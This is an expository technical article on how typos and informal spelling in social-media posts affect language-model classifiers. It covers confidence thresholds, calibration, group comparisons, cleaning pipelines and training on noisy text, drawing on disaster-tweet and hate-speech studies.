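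Requests for help remain difficult to classify. In Ativo and colleagues' test, GPT-4o's F1 was 0.526 for requests, compared with 0.885 for injured or dead people. *Edge-Deployable LLMs for Classification and Value-of-Information Ranking of Disaster-Related Tweets* reports results for seven small open models on all of HumAID. Qwen3 8B was the best overall but scored only 0.394 on requests. The small models mostly found the real requests but also flagged many other tweets. Google's Gemma 2 2B found 82% of the requests, but only 9% of the tweets it flagged were requests. The researchers tested whether the order and clarity of the definitions in the prompt explained why some classes scored poorly, and found no clear link. They left the wording of the tweets themselves for future work.

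## Confidence scores and group comparisons on noisy posts

GPT-4o, the best of the six models in the disaster study, mislabelled about a fifth of the tweets. An emergency service could still use such a model if it knew which labels to trust. Many systems therefore use a confidence score, accepting a label automatically if its score reaches a threshold and sending the other posts to a person. A small loss of accuracy from typing errors can make this unreliable, because the threshold usually leaves little room for extra mistakes.

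### Where the score comes from

A fine-tuned classifier produces a confidence score, the highest of its label probabilities, and decision models return one too. Prompted models often don't, so people use substitutes. For *MASH* (2025), a dataset of social media posts about hurricanes, researchers had a model label each post three times. They accepted the label if all three answers agreed and had people review the ambiguous cases.

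A score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that about 90% of the labels with a score of 0.9 are correct. Researchers usually measure this by sorting the labels into bins of similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of labels in bin $b$ and $n$ is the total. This expected calibration error can hide large problems. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, tested Laya, an open decision model, on 1,065 synthetic texts and found an overall calibration error of only 0.073. But on questions with at least eleven options, its average confidence was 95% and its accuracy was 72%. It was slightly underconfident on questions with three to five options, which partly cancelled out the overconfidence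 in the overall figure.

Software may also report a "confidence" that differs from the model's top probability. Delaunay found that the program Ollama rescales this probability, so that 0.896 becomes 0.844 in a three-way choice. An earlier version turned the same probabilities into 0.632, so a threshold of 0.8 would accept the label in the later version and reject it in the earlier one.

### Setting the threshold

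Suppose an operator promises that at least 95% of automatically accepted labels will be correct. The simplest way to choose a confidence threshold is to label a sample of posts by hand, sort them by the model's confidence, and take the lowest threshold above which at least 95% of the model's labels are correct.

This method fails about as often as it works. The search stops as soon as the sample accuracy reaches 95%, so the true accuracy is probably close to 95% but could be above or below it. *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, an audit of decision models dated December 2026, measured this in 190 set-ups by drawing thousands of calibration samples for each. In 147 set-ups, the method chose a threshold that was too low in clearly more than the allowed 5% of samples.

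A safer rule, Learn then Test, requires a statistical margin. It accepts a threshold only if the sample result would be unlikely with a true accuracy below 95%. If all $n$ accepted sample posts are right, the condition is

$$0.95^n \le 0.05$$

which requires 59 posts. (A closely related Bayesian rule in the audit needs 58.) With one wrong label among them, 93 are necessary. This rule kept the promise in all 190 set-ups but left more work for people. With Jev, a commercial decision model from the company TypeSafe, it accepted an average of 478 labels per 1,000, compared with 659 for the simple rule.

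The minimum sample size makes it hard to guarantee anything about rare classes. For example, the 13 training tweets about missing or found people from Cyclone Idai are too few to set a separate 95% threshold, even if the model classified them all correctly.

A confidence threshold that works for one task may also fail for another. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, tested Jev on 18 labelling tasks, such as stance, misinformation and the structure of Reddit discussions. Across their 15 main tasks, labels with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right a median of 81.5% of the time and covered a median of 38% of the texts. On a task about empathy in peer-support conversations, 78% of the texts received a confidence that high, but only 38% of those labels were right. Ibrahim and Zaki recommend checking a small hand-labelled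 sample for each concept before relying on a threshold.

### How typing errors break a 95% promise

The audit tested Jev and Laya on short requests to a voice assistant, in English and Portuguese, with five possible labels per request. The researchers set the thresholds on clean requests, then added noise to 1,000 other requests per language. They put typos in 5%, 10% or 20% of the words by replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key, deleting it, doubling it or swapping it with the next one. In other conditions, they swapped neighbouring words, lower-cased the text and removed its punctuation, or removed accents. A mixed condition combined all of these.

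Typos and mixed noise lowered Jev's accuracy by 0.7 to 2.2 points on average. A version of Laya fine-tuned on about 11,000 Portuguese requests lost 2.4 to 5.7 points, and the original version lost 4.6 to 9.6. Word swaps and missing punctuation had almost no effect on their own. The last two columns of the table give the share of calibration samples for which the Bayesian rule's threshold let accuracy among accepted labels fall below 95%.

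| Model | Clean accuracy | Typos in 10% of words | Mixed noise, 10% | Promise broken, clean | Promise broken, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, Portuguese | 95.0% | 93.9% | 93.9% | 0% | 15% |
| Jev, English | 96.1% | 94.7% | 94.8% | 0% | 75% |
| Laya fine-tuned, Portuguese | 97.3% | 94.4% | 93.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Laya fine-tuned, English | 97.3% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 0% | 97% |
| Laya original, Portuguese | 73.2% | 68.6% | 64.6% | 18% | 98% |
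| Laya original, English | 81.6% | 75.2% | 74.4% | 1% | 18% |

Of the twelve conditions with typos or mixed noise, the guarantee failed in nine for Jev and eleven for the fine-tuned Laya. Learn then Test did no better, because its guarantee depends on new requests resembling the calibration sample.

The important quantity is the slack, the amount by which accuracy among accepted labels exceeds the target. Jev's English accuracy was above 95%, so in the audit's tests on clean text its thresholds accepted about 99% of the requests. That left roughly one percentage point of slack, which mixed noise eliminated. Jev was less accurate in Portuguese, so its thresholds sent more of the doubtful requests to people, which probably explains why accuracy among accepted labels fell below the target less often there.

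In a hypothetical example, a model labels 1,000 posts and gets 900 right. The software accepts 800 of those labels, of which 764, or 95.5%, are right. The target of 95% requires 760, so only four more accepted labels can be wrong. Typos then make the model wrong on 20 more posts, all among the accepted ones. Overall accuracy falls two points to 88%, and accuracy on the accepted labels falls to 93%, below the target.

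| | Accepted labels | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean posts | 800 | 764 | 95.5% |
| Noisy posts, confidence stays high | 800 | 744 | 93.0% |
| Noisy posts, confidence of those 20 falls below the threshold | 780 | 744 | 95.4% |

In the last row, the promise still holds because the software sends the 20 damaged posts to a person. A confidence threshold can therefore still work on noisy posts if the score falls when a typo misleads the model.

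The audit's other experiment suggests that a model's confidence score on clean text is a poor guide to which labels typos will change. The researchers took 200 Portuguese requests and looked for the most harmful typos in each. One typo changed the fine-tuned Laya's label on 27.5% of the requests, two on 59% and three on 77.5%. The labels that changed had a median confidence of 0.9999 before the typos. In one English request, writing "temprature" for "temperature" changed the label from a weather query to playing music. Random typos do much less damage than these worst cases, and the experiment did not include Jev.

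Recalibrating on clean text only partly corrects confidence scores on noisy text. Khan and Misri altered their texts in six ways, and converting everything to capitals did the most harm. It lowered Laya's accuracy from 68% to 50% and raised its calibration error, averaged over question types, from 0.170 to 0.260. A correction fitted on clean text reduced this error to 0.169, while one fitted on the capitalised text reduced it to 0.116. Calibration on clean English samples also transfers poorly to other languages. In the audit, a threshold set in English met the 95% target for Jev in only 8 of 51 other languages and regional versions.

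The audit text was noisier than most posts. If Jev's loss were proportional to the misspelling rate, it would be about 0.2 points at the rate Dawkins and colleagues seem to have found on X, and a threshold with half a point of slack would hold. Hurried messages during a disaster may be much noisier, so a calibration sample should come from the posts the system will receive, with their typos left in.

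### When one group's posts are noisier

Researchers often use a classifier's labels to compare groups of writers, for example to ask which community posts more hate speech. Let $\pi$ be the true share of hateful posts in a group, $r$ the share of those that the classifier finds, and $f$ the share of harmless posts that it wrongly flags. The measured share is then

$$m = r\pi + f(1-\pi)$$

Suppose two groups write 1,000 posts each, and 100 in each group are hateful. A classifier finds 80 of the hateful posts in each group, but it wrongly flags 2% of the first group's harmless posts and 5% of the second group's, because those contain more typos. It reports 98 hateful posts in the first group and 125 in the second, so the second group would appear to post 28% more hate speech even though both posted the same amount. If typos instead hid hateful words, so that the classifier found only 60 of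 the second group's 100 hateful posts and wrongly flagged 2% of its harmless ones, it would report 78 and that group would seem less hateful than the first.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that even labels with 95% accuracy can distort a result if the errors are related to what the researcher compares. In the example, 95% accuracy allows 50 errors per group. If all 50 were false alarms in one group and missed posts in the other, the classifier would label 150 posts as hateful in the first group and 50 in the second. According to *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a researcher who relies on such labels may find a difference that does not exist, miss a real one, get its direction wrong or misjudge its size.

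The same errors can also be mistaken for prejudice in the model. A researcher who knows the true labels would see that the classifier wrongly flags 5% of the second group's harmless posts but only 2% of the first group's, and might conclude that it is biased against the second group's identity or opinions. The wrongly flagged writers suffer the same harm either way, but the remedy is different if typos are the cause. The lower scores on disaster tweets from non-English-speaking countries, for instance, have several possible explanations.

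If researchers hand-label a sample from each group, they can estimate $r$ and $f$ separately and solve the equation for the true share:

$$\pi=\frac{m-f}{r-f}$$

For the second group this gives (0.125 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 10%, which is the correct figure. The samples have to be large, since reliably detecting a difference between false-alarm rates of 2% and 5% takes about 600 harmless posts per group.

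### Noise and measured bias

Noise distorts a comparison most when it pushes labels in one direction. In September 2026, Ryu, Lee and colleagues tested this in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, using language models as judges of social bias. The models judged 3,822 answers that Llama 3.1 8B wrote about short scenes with two named people. In one scene, two employees work a double shift, one is exhausted by noon, and the question is who lacked stamina. The judge decided whether each answer favoured the first person, the second or neither. Ryu and colleagues counted a choice of either person as biased.

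They added typos, used informal spellings such as "u" for "you", removed punctuation, or added sentence endings from several varieties of English. A combined condition applied the first three changes. They compared each judge's decision on the noisy text with its decision on the clean text. The table shows the results for typos at the setting they consider most realistic, which altered 27% of the words.

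| Judge | Decisions changed | Neutral to biased | Biased to neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.7% | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.0% | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.2% | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% | 30 | 24 |

Llama judged about 45% of the clean texts biased. The typos raised that share to about 51%, although they added no content. For GPT-5.4, the net change was less than 0.2 percentage points. Combined noise raised Llama's count of new biased judgments to 288. Under the same noise, GPT-5.4 switched to neutral slightly more often than to biased, but chance could explain the difference.

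The distortion also varied by topic. Under combined noise, across the four judges, 10.2% of neutral decisions about religion changed to biased, compared with 3.7% of those about age. A comparison between topics could therefore be misleading even if all the texts were equally noisy.

Ryu and colleagues suggest that a neutral decision requires the whole text, while a single surviving fragment can support a biased one. But Llama's results could also mean that noise pushed the model towards its usual answer. Of its 288 new biased judgments under combined noise, 258 were for the second person, whom it had already chosen about twice as often as the first on clean text. If noise does have this effect, it could make a hate speech classifier whose usual answer is "not hateful" miss more hateful posts.

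The study is therefore better evidence that noise can shift labels systematically than that noise makes posts look more hateful. Its texts came from a model, and the researchers did not have people check that the altered versions kept their meaning. Typos also damaged the names that the judges had to match. The noise was heavy too, since even the mildest typo setting altered 11.5% of the words, while annotators changed only 6.9% of the words in English posts to standard forms. At that setting, the four judges still made 288 changes towards bias and 37 away from it, but weaker judges probably account for most of them. The study also did not compare groups of writers, and its results would suggest a false difference between groups only if one group's posts were noisier and the judge was as sensitive to noise as Llama.

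Dialect can produce a similar gap without any noise. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) gave 19 models the same 20 messages in Standard American English and in African American Vernacular English. On average, the models labeled the African American Vernacular English versions toxic about 9 percentage points more often and angry about 15 points more often. The toxicity gap appeared in 18 of the 19 models and the anger gap in all 19. African American Vernacular English has its own consistent grammar, so these differences are bias against a way of writing, not mistakes caused by damaged text.

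Correcting only the typos in a group's posts and classifying them again would help separate the effect of typing errors from the effect of dialect on the gap between groups. The correction should shrink the part of the gap that comes from typing errors and leave the rest. The test works only if the correction doesn't change the dialect.

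## Cleaning posts before classification

Correcting typos is one form of normalisation, which means putting a post into a more standard form before a classifier processes it. Normalisation made sense for older classifiers that counted words, because they treated "watr" and "water" as unrelated. Large language models have trained on a lot of messy text and can often connect the two on their own. *Pre-Editorial Normalization for Automatically Transcribed Medieval Manuscripts in Old French and Latin* (2026), which also reviews work on social media text, cites recent studies in which such models handle non-standard posts better than earlier models did, even without a cleaning step. Cleaning can also do harm, because each step may delete something the model would have used.

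### One post through the pipeline

Suppose someone on Mill Road posts this, with a link to a photo at the end:

> @CountyRescue 𝐇𝐄𝐋𝐏 we r soooooo thirsty, no drinking watr on Mill Road 🙏 #MillRoadFlood

A thorough cleaning program might change it as follows:

| Step | Change |
|---|---|
| Unicode normalisation | "𝐇𝐄𝐋𝐏", in bold letters meant for mathematics, becomes plain "HELP" |
| Masking | "@CountyRescue" becomes "@USER" and the link becomes "URL" |
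| Hashtag splitting | "#MillRoadFlood" becomes "Mill Road Flood" |
| Emoji conversion | 🙏 becomes "folded hands" |
| Shortening | "soooooo" becomes "sooo" |
| Spelling correction | "r" becomes "are" and "watr" becomes "water" |
| Rewriting by a language model | The whole post becomes "We need drinking water on Mill Road." |

Cleaning steps can interfere with one another. Chhabra and Vishwakarma (2024), in *Hate Content Detection via Novel Pre-Processing Sequencing and Ensemble Methods*, give the example of "2nite", which loses its meaning if a program deletes digits before it expands slang. Alothman, Benhidour and Kerrache (2025), in *Offensive Language Detection on Social Media Using XLNet*, list lower-casing before splitting hashtags at capital letters. If their program ran in that order, it removed the capitals before it could use them to split the hashtags.

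The order of the cleaning steps seems to matter little, as long as it is sensible. Magsarjav, Humphries and colleagues (2026), in *Best Preprocessing Techniques for Sentiment Analysis*, tried 15 orders on three sets of tweets, with 5,120 combinations of cleaning tools in each. For their best classifier, a support vector machine that works from words, the average F1 of the best and worst orders differed by at most 0.4 points.

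### Unicode normalisation

Unicode defines two kinds of equivalence between characters, as *Data interference* (2025) explains. Canonical equivalence covers different encodings of the same character, such as "é" stored as one character or as "e" plus a separate accent. Compatibility equivalence is looser and includes variants in style, such as a bold mathematical "H" and an ordinary one. The normalisation forms NFC and NFD handle only canonical equivalents. NFKC and NFKD also replace compatibility variants, so they would repair the bold "HELP". None of the four turns a Cyrillic "а" into the Latin "a" it resembles, because Unicode treats them as different letters, so a program needs a separate table for such look-alikes.

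The best measurements of this step come from tests of AI-text detectors, which people try to fool with unusual characters. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) inserted invisible characters into documents, after which one detector wrongly flagged 98.5% of the human-written ones as AI-written. Deleting the invisible characters, replacing look-alike characters using a table of 47 pairs, and applying NFKC normalization reduced the false-alarm rate to 1.0% and restored 97% of the documents exactly.

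Unicode's official list of look-alikes, a longer table, did worse. It repaired 98.0% of the swapped letters, compared with 61.8% for the short table, but detection did not recover. Four of the nine detectors also raised more false alarms on unaltered human text, which did not happen with the short table. The official list probably does harm because it was designed to expose deceptive names, so it also pairs ordinary characters such as capital "I" and small "l", which damages normal words in running text.

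The effect of cleaning also depends on which texts are cleaned. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), another study of AI-text detection, found that cleaning the texts to be classified was an effective defence, but cleaning the training texts removed the altered examples from which the detector learned to handle such text.

Its pipeline also deletes accents and every invisible formatting character, which is risky on social media. Without its accent, the Spanish "papá" (dad) becomes "papa" (potato). Without its invisible joiners, the family emoji becomes four separate people. A moderation system should record any look-alike letters before it replaces them, since the writer may have used them to evade detection.

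### Links, user names and hashtags

User names and link addresses are mostly rare strings that a tokeniser cuts into many pieces. Masking them saves tokens and prevents a classifier from learning that a particular account always gets a particular label. In the flood post, however, masking hides that the writer is addressing a rescue service, which suggests that the post is a request for help. A developer could keep a list of official accounts and give them their own placeholder, for example "@RESCUE". For BERTweet, a placeholder is better than deletion because its initial training data contained placeholders.

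Splitting hashtags into words can improve sentiment classification, although the evidence is old. *Multi-task Pairwise Neural Ranking for Hashtag Segmentation* (2019) tested a splitter on 3,384 tweets whose hashtags it could divide. Splitting raised average recall by about two points, from 61.7, in a sentiment classifier that predates BERT's wide use. In 125 of the tweets, the only words with a clear sentiment were inside a hashtag. However, splitting may turn a name into ordinary words, as when "#MeToo", which refers to a movement, becomes "me too", a phrase that only expresses agreement.

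Some pipelines delete hashtags altogether. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of hate speech in Bangla, deleted them even in the light cleaning it used for transformers. In the Mill Road post, deleting the hashtag would remove the only mention of a flood.

### Emojis and stretched words

Emojis carry information, as *FinMoji* showed for investors' posts, so deleting them is usually a mistake. Replacing emojis with their official names helps models whose tokenisers don't recognise them. But the name describes the picture and may not reflect how people use the emoji. "Folded hands" can be a plea, a prayer or a thank-you, and a skull often means that the writer is laughing. If people use a harmless-looking emoji as a coded insult, its name is likely to look harmless too.

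Shortening "soooooo" to "sooo" keeps a sign of the emphasis that "so" would lose. Reducing every repeated letter to one would also damage words with real double letters, turning "need" into "ned". A program can also count the stretched words and pass the number to the classifier separately. El Haddaoui, Chiheb and colleagues (2025), in *Sentiment Analysis in SemEval*, report this count among the features that earlier systems used.

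### Spelling correction

Magsarjav and colleagues found that spelling correction explained little of the variation in F1 scores among classifiers that count words, although one would expect these classifiers to gain most from it, since they count every misspelling as a new word. They tested the classifiers with three spelling correctors and with none, then used an analysis of variance to estimate how much of the variation went with each choice. By their published figures, the choice of corrector accounts for 0.4%, 0.5% and 3.0% of the variation on the three sets of tweets, and the choice of tokeniser accounts for 18 to 28%.

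They call spelling correction the least useful technique and advise against it. It was the least useful on only two of the three datasets, since removing common words mattered even less on the airline tweets. The advice still seems sound, because using no corrector worked as well as the best corrector and better than the other two. Lower-casing was the only cleaning step that consistently gave a major improvement, which makes sense for classifiers that would otherwise count "Water" and "water" as different words.

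Magsarjav and colleagues suspect that correctors add as much noise as they remove because they ignore context. Names are especially prone to wrong corrections. *Byte-Level Grammatical Error Correction Using Synthetic and Curated Corpora* (2023) reports that correction models working on word pieces tended to change a misspelled place name into the name of a different place. After such a change, a disaster tweet about Alapuzha might keep the same label but send rescuers to the wrong town.

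Correction can also erase deliberate choices. Sperduti and Moreo point out that many words have no single standard form ("labor" and "labour" are both correct) and that normalisation can remove dialect that a task depends on. If someone misspells an insult to get past a filter, a corrector may replace it with a similarly spelled harmless word.

### Rewriting by a language model

A language model can use the whole sentence to decide what a misspelled word means. In *Does Correction Remain A Problem For Large Language Models?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 correct 500 English sentences without example corrections in the prompt, and human judges accepted 92.4% of the results. On Chinese sentences, the model changed correct wording more often as sentences got longer, apparently because it tended to use more common expressions.

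*LLM-based Semantic Augmentation for Harmful Content Detection* (2025) reports that language models often refused or softened the text when simply asked to clean and explain a hateful meme. A classifier that receives only the softened text could easily label it harmless. The researchers instead asked for an explanation and a list of the offensive terms, and added both to the original text.

Evidence that rewriting improves classification is limited. *Are Large Language Models Good Data Preprocessors?* (2025) tested three models on cleaning automatically generated meme captions, which a classifier then used to detect persuasion techniques. Captions cleaned by GPT-4 gave significantly better results than uncleaned ones (p = 0.016 after correction for three tests), but those cleaned by Llama 3.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 did not (p = 0.20 and 0.70). The researchers couldn't tell whether the gain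 came from correcting bad captions or from filtering them out. Errors in machine-made captions also differ from those in people's posts.

There is clearer evidence that rewriting removes clues about the writer. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) trained classifiers to identify writers' first languages from their academic abstracts in English. After language models rewrote the abstracts, F1 fell by up to 0.263 on recent ones. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), rewriting also pushed classifiers towards one answer, for example by making them label more authors as older. Cleaning posts this way could therefore create or hide differences between the groups of writers a researcher is comparing.

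Cleaning a post probably also risks removing its irony. "Great, more rain, just what we needed" might become "More rain is welcome", which reverses its meaning, or "More rain is unwelcome", which keeps the meaning but loses the mockery.

### Raw and cleaned versions of the same posts

The most useful test is to classify the same posts with and without cleaning. *Efficient Hate Speech Detection* (Abusaqer, Saquer and Shatnawi, 2025) did this with 48,049 human-labelled posts, mostly tweets. The cleaning program removed links, user names, common words and special characters. It also lower-cased the text and turned emojis and numbers into words, but it did not correct spelling. The table gives accuracy in percent.

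| Model | Raw | Cleaned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 91.48 | 89.40 | −2.1 |
| BERT | 91.40 | 89.74 | −1.7 |
| DistilBERT | 91.38 | 89.27 | −2.1 |
| ALBERT | 90.92 | 88.75 | −2.2 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 90.61 | 89.07 | −1.5 |
| CatBoost | 88.60 | 88.42 | −0.2 |
| Support vector machine | 88.50 | 88.56 | +0.1 |

Cleaning made all five transformers less accurate but barely affected the two classifiers that use weighted word counts. BERT lost accuracy mainly because it missed more hateful posts, 11.8% after cleaning compared with 7.6% before, although a slightly larger share of the posts it flagged were actually hateful.

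Abusaqer and colleagues suggest that cleaning deletes context that transformers can use. This is plausible, but the dataset's design might also explain part of the drop in performance. The dataset combines three collections in which 83%, 32% and 26% of the posts count as hateful. A classifier that knew only which collection a post came from, and always gave that collection's most common label, would be right 76% of the time, compared with 58% for always answering "hateful". If raw posts from different collections differ in their formatting, for example in leftover HTML codes, a transformer could learn to recognise the source. Cleaning would then remove a shortcut that doesn't exist on a real platform.

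The test also applied all the steps at once, so it can't show which of them hurt performance. Removing common words is a likely cause, since transformers use words such as "you" and "they" to work out whom a sentence is about. A poor choice of steps can do much more harm than this. *The Text Classification Pipeline* (2025) cites work in which one lowered accuracy by over 25% with the same model and dataset.

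Few studies seem to directly compare how prompted classifiers perform on raw and cleaned social media posts. The closest evidence is Delaunay's test on other kinds of text, in which lower-casing and removing punctuation, two standard cleaning steps, usually lowered accuracy slightly.

### How transformers came to rely less on cleaning

El Haddaoui and colleagues examined the top five systems from each year of the sentiment contests at SemEval, an annual language-processing competition, from 2013 to 2021. Nearly all the tweets needed some cleaning, and the leading teams typically used one to four techniques. The most common were lower-casing and removing links, user names and special characters. Few teams corrected spelling. Transformer-based systems used cleaning less than the others, but this is weak evidence that cleaning would have hurt them, because not all teams published comparisons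 with raw text.

By 2023, researchers were asking whether large language models needed errors corrected at all. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to classify the sentiment of film-review sentences from SST-2, first in their original form and then with added errors. Without examples in the prompt, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 86.0%, a drop of 6.8 points that matches the paper's text but not its table, which prints 5.2%. With a few examples, accuracy fell from 95.8% to 91.9%. On Chinese reviews, where the researchers replaced 5% of the characters with similar-looking or similar-sounding ones, the drops were only 0.4 and 0.8 points.

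Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model tolerates some noise. Their English result may not apply to typos, because the added errors were missing, extra or replaced words and wrong verb forms, with up to four per sentence. Even a perfect corrector could have recovered only 6.8 points on these sentences, and a real one would have recovered less.

### Which models gain from cleaning

Tao and colleagues argue that the choice of cleaning steps should depend on the model. They expect spelling correction to help most in search systems that compare sentence embeddings, because wrong letters change the embeddings strongly. They expect it to help large language models less, because errors reduce their performance less sharply.

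Tao and colleagues' figures only partly support this. With 10% of characters replaced, the embedding models lost 37 to 49% of their quality, and the language models' next-token probabilities moved by 35 to 52% of the largest possible shift. Neither group looks clearly more robust, although the two measures are hard to compare. Tao and colleagues also inferred the benefit of cleaning from the damage caused by noise and did not report testing a spelling corrector.

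A better reason to expect smaller gains from cleaning is that a prompted classifier's label often stays the same when the probabilities shift. Large models can also do some cleaning themselves. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) tested Qwen3 30B on maths problems with invisible characters inserted between the visible ones. In 67.3% of its answers, the model first wrote out a clean version of the problem, sometimes with mistakes, and then tried to solve it. A classifier that has to reply with only a label can't write out a clean version first.

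Cleaning posts can help small fine-tuned classifiers a lot. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, built a Polish safety classifier with 124 million parameters that flags hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. They trained it on text with typos, missing accents and look-alike letters, but altered characters still lowered its macro F1 by about nine points. A clean-up step just before classification recovered 6.9 of those points without retraining and reduced the flip rate from 8.7% to 3.0%.

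This is consistent with the losses in the hate speech comparison, because Górski and colleagues undid specific disguises and left the rest of the text largely alone, whereas Abusaqer and colleagues deleted common words, punctuation and names from every post. Repairing only the specific damage in a post seems much safer than general cleaning.

### Testing on one's own posts

An emergency service cannot determine from these results whether to clean its own messages. It can test this by classifying a random sample of recent posts twice, once raw and once cleaned, and checking both sets of answers against human labels.

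To compare accuracy with and without cleaning, people need to label only the posts whose predicted label changes, since the model is either right both times or wrong both times on the rest. Suppose cleaning changes 80 labels in a sample of 1,200 posts. The human labels show that 48 right answers became wrong, 24 wrong answers became right and 8 changed from one wrong label to another. Accuracy has fallen by 2 points, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.007, so the cleaning step should be removed. With only 300 posts and the same proportions, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in four. Macro F1 and recall for rare classes require labels for the whole sample, and the extra labelling is worthwhile if missed requests matter most. Labellers should always see the original post.

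Adding cleaning steps one at a time helps, starting with those that change the text least, such as repairing look-alike letters. For spelling correction, a list of local place names that the program must leave unchanged would prevent some of the worst errors. A developer who fine-tunes a classifier should compare cleaning only the incoming posts with cleaning the training data too, because *DeBERTa-ConPara* found that this choice determined whether cleaning helped. The developer should repeat the test whenever the model changes, since a new tokeniser may handle emojis and hashtags that the old one couldn't.

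## Training on noisy text and reading characters directly

Besides cleaning posts, a developer can train the model on text that contains errors, or choose one that reads individual characters, so that a typo can't split a word into unfamiliar pieces. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) cites a 2018 study in which training on noisy text reduced the harm that noise did to the neural networks of the time.

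### How noise augmentation works

Noise augmentation adds corrupted texts to the training data and keeps their labels. A developer would typically go through five steps:

1. Take a sample of recent posts and count which errors occur and how often.
2. Write a program that makes the same kinds of error at similar rates.
3. Run it on a share of the training texts before the tokeniser reads them, and leave the labels alone.
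4. Train the classifier on the mixture.
5. Test it on clean posts and on noisy posts separately, because a single average could hide a loss on one of them.

A corrupted copy of the flood post might contain "no drnking water on Mill Road", still with the label "requests or urgent needs". The tokeniser splits "drnking" into fragments, and training pushes the model to treat them as it treats "drinking". If $\ell(x,y)$ is the model's error on text $x$ with label $y$, $\tilde x$ is the corrupted version of $x$, and $s$ is the share of corrupted texts, training minimises

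$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[(1-s)\,\ell(x_i,y_i)+s\,\ell(\tilde x_i,y_i)\Big]$$

The share of training samples to corrupt and the noise rate within each sample are separate choices. *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025) corrupts about 10% of the characters in 30% of the training samples. This is heavy noise for the affected emails, since it damages about two in five of their five-letter words.

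Some developers disturb the token vectors instead of the letters. *Gradient Masters at BLP-2025 Task 1* (2025), a hate speech system for Bengali YouTube comments, uses the same formula with $s=0.5$, but replaces the corrupted text with the original vectors plus a small step $\Delta$:

$$\Delta=\epsilon\cdot\text{sign}(\nabla \ell)$$

The gradient $\nabla\ell$ gives the direction in which the model's error grows fastest, so training prepares the model for the small shift that would increase its error most. This takes little compute, but it imitates typos poorly because a typo usually changes the number of tokens in a word, which $\Delta$ does not.

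### Large gains at noise rates that posts seldom reach

Tao and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on clean text and then again with character noise in part of the training texts. They adjusted every parameter in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. For the 7-billion-parameter model they used LoRA, which trains small added components, here about 0.5% of the parameters, and leaves the rest unchanged. The models sorted news into four topics and judged whether film-review sentences were positive or negative.

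The paper emphasises two results. On news, the smaller model gained 13 percentage points with 30% of characters corrupted, and its accuracy on clean text hardly changed. On sentiment, the larger model gained 5, 6 and 19 points at noise rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. The paper prints these gains with a percent sign, but they are percentage points. For example, the gain of 19 is a rise from 55% to 74%, a relative increase of 35%.

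The full results are less encouraging. This table gives the change in accuracy, in points, from adding noise to the training data:

| Model and task | Clean | 5% of characters | 10% | 15% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, news | +1 | −3 | +2 | +6 | +5 | +13 |
| 1.5B, sentiment | −3 | −2 | −2 | −5 | −3 | +5 |
| 7B, news | −4 | −5 | −3 | −6 | −5 | +5 |
| 7B, sentiment | 0 | +1 | +5 | +2 | +6 | +19 |

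Noise training improved accuracy in all four set-ups at the 30% error rate, which damages about 83% of five-letter words. At 5%, it lowered accuracy in three of the four, and the average change across all four was a loss of 2.3 points. Differences of two or three points may be chance, because the smaller model's accuracy on sentiment without noise training rose from 79% to 81% when the error rate rose from 10% to 15%. Even so, these results are no reason to expect a benefit on ordinary posts, where the share of wrong letters is probably below 1%.

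The kind of noise in the training data may also matter. In a separate experiment, Tao and colleagues trained BERT to give similar sentences similar vectors, and half of the training pairs matched a clean sentence with a copy containing character noise. With 10% of characters wrong, the model kept 59% of its quality, up from 52%, but it did slightly worse on clean text. Training on character noise helped only against character noise. A mixture of character, word and keyboard noise worked as well against wrong letters and also kept the model robust to missing words.

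This did not hold for general language models. Training them on either character noise or missing words reduced the shift in next-token probabilities under character noise from 0.30 to 0.17. The two averages cover different sets of models, so the match may be partly a coincidence. Training on a mixture of noise types still seems safer, because real posts combine several kinds.

Making a finished model robust to noise is riskier. When Tao and colleagues briefly retrained the last four layers of finished models on character noise, accuracy on the actual tasks fell to almost zero. Retraining in steps a tenth of the size avoided this but gained only 5 to 8 points on sentiment. They recommend including the noise when the model first learns the task.

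### Small gains at milder noise rates

*Confidence Is Not a Promise*, an audit of decision models, used noise closer to real typing. Its researchers fine-tuned Laya on requests to a voice assistant, once on clean text and once with a random alteration, such as typos or missing punctuation, in half of the training items. They tested both versions on clean requests and on requests with mixed noise, including typos in 10% of words, and averaged the results over three training runs.

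| Language | Change on clean text | 95% interval | Change on noisy text | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | +0.3 | −0.1 to 0.8 | +1.6 | 0.7 to 2.4 |
| English | +0.3 | −0.2 to 0.8 | +0.8 | 0.1 to 1.5 |

The researchers decided in advance to accept a loss of up to two points on clean text, and the intervals rule out a loss that large. In Portuguese, mixed noise lowered accuracy from 96.4% to 93.0%, and training with noise raised it to 94.6%, recovering about half of the loss. This training needs no extra labels, but 94.6% is still below the audit's 95% target. A confidence threshold that accepts nearly every request would therefore still fall short of the promised accuracy.

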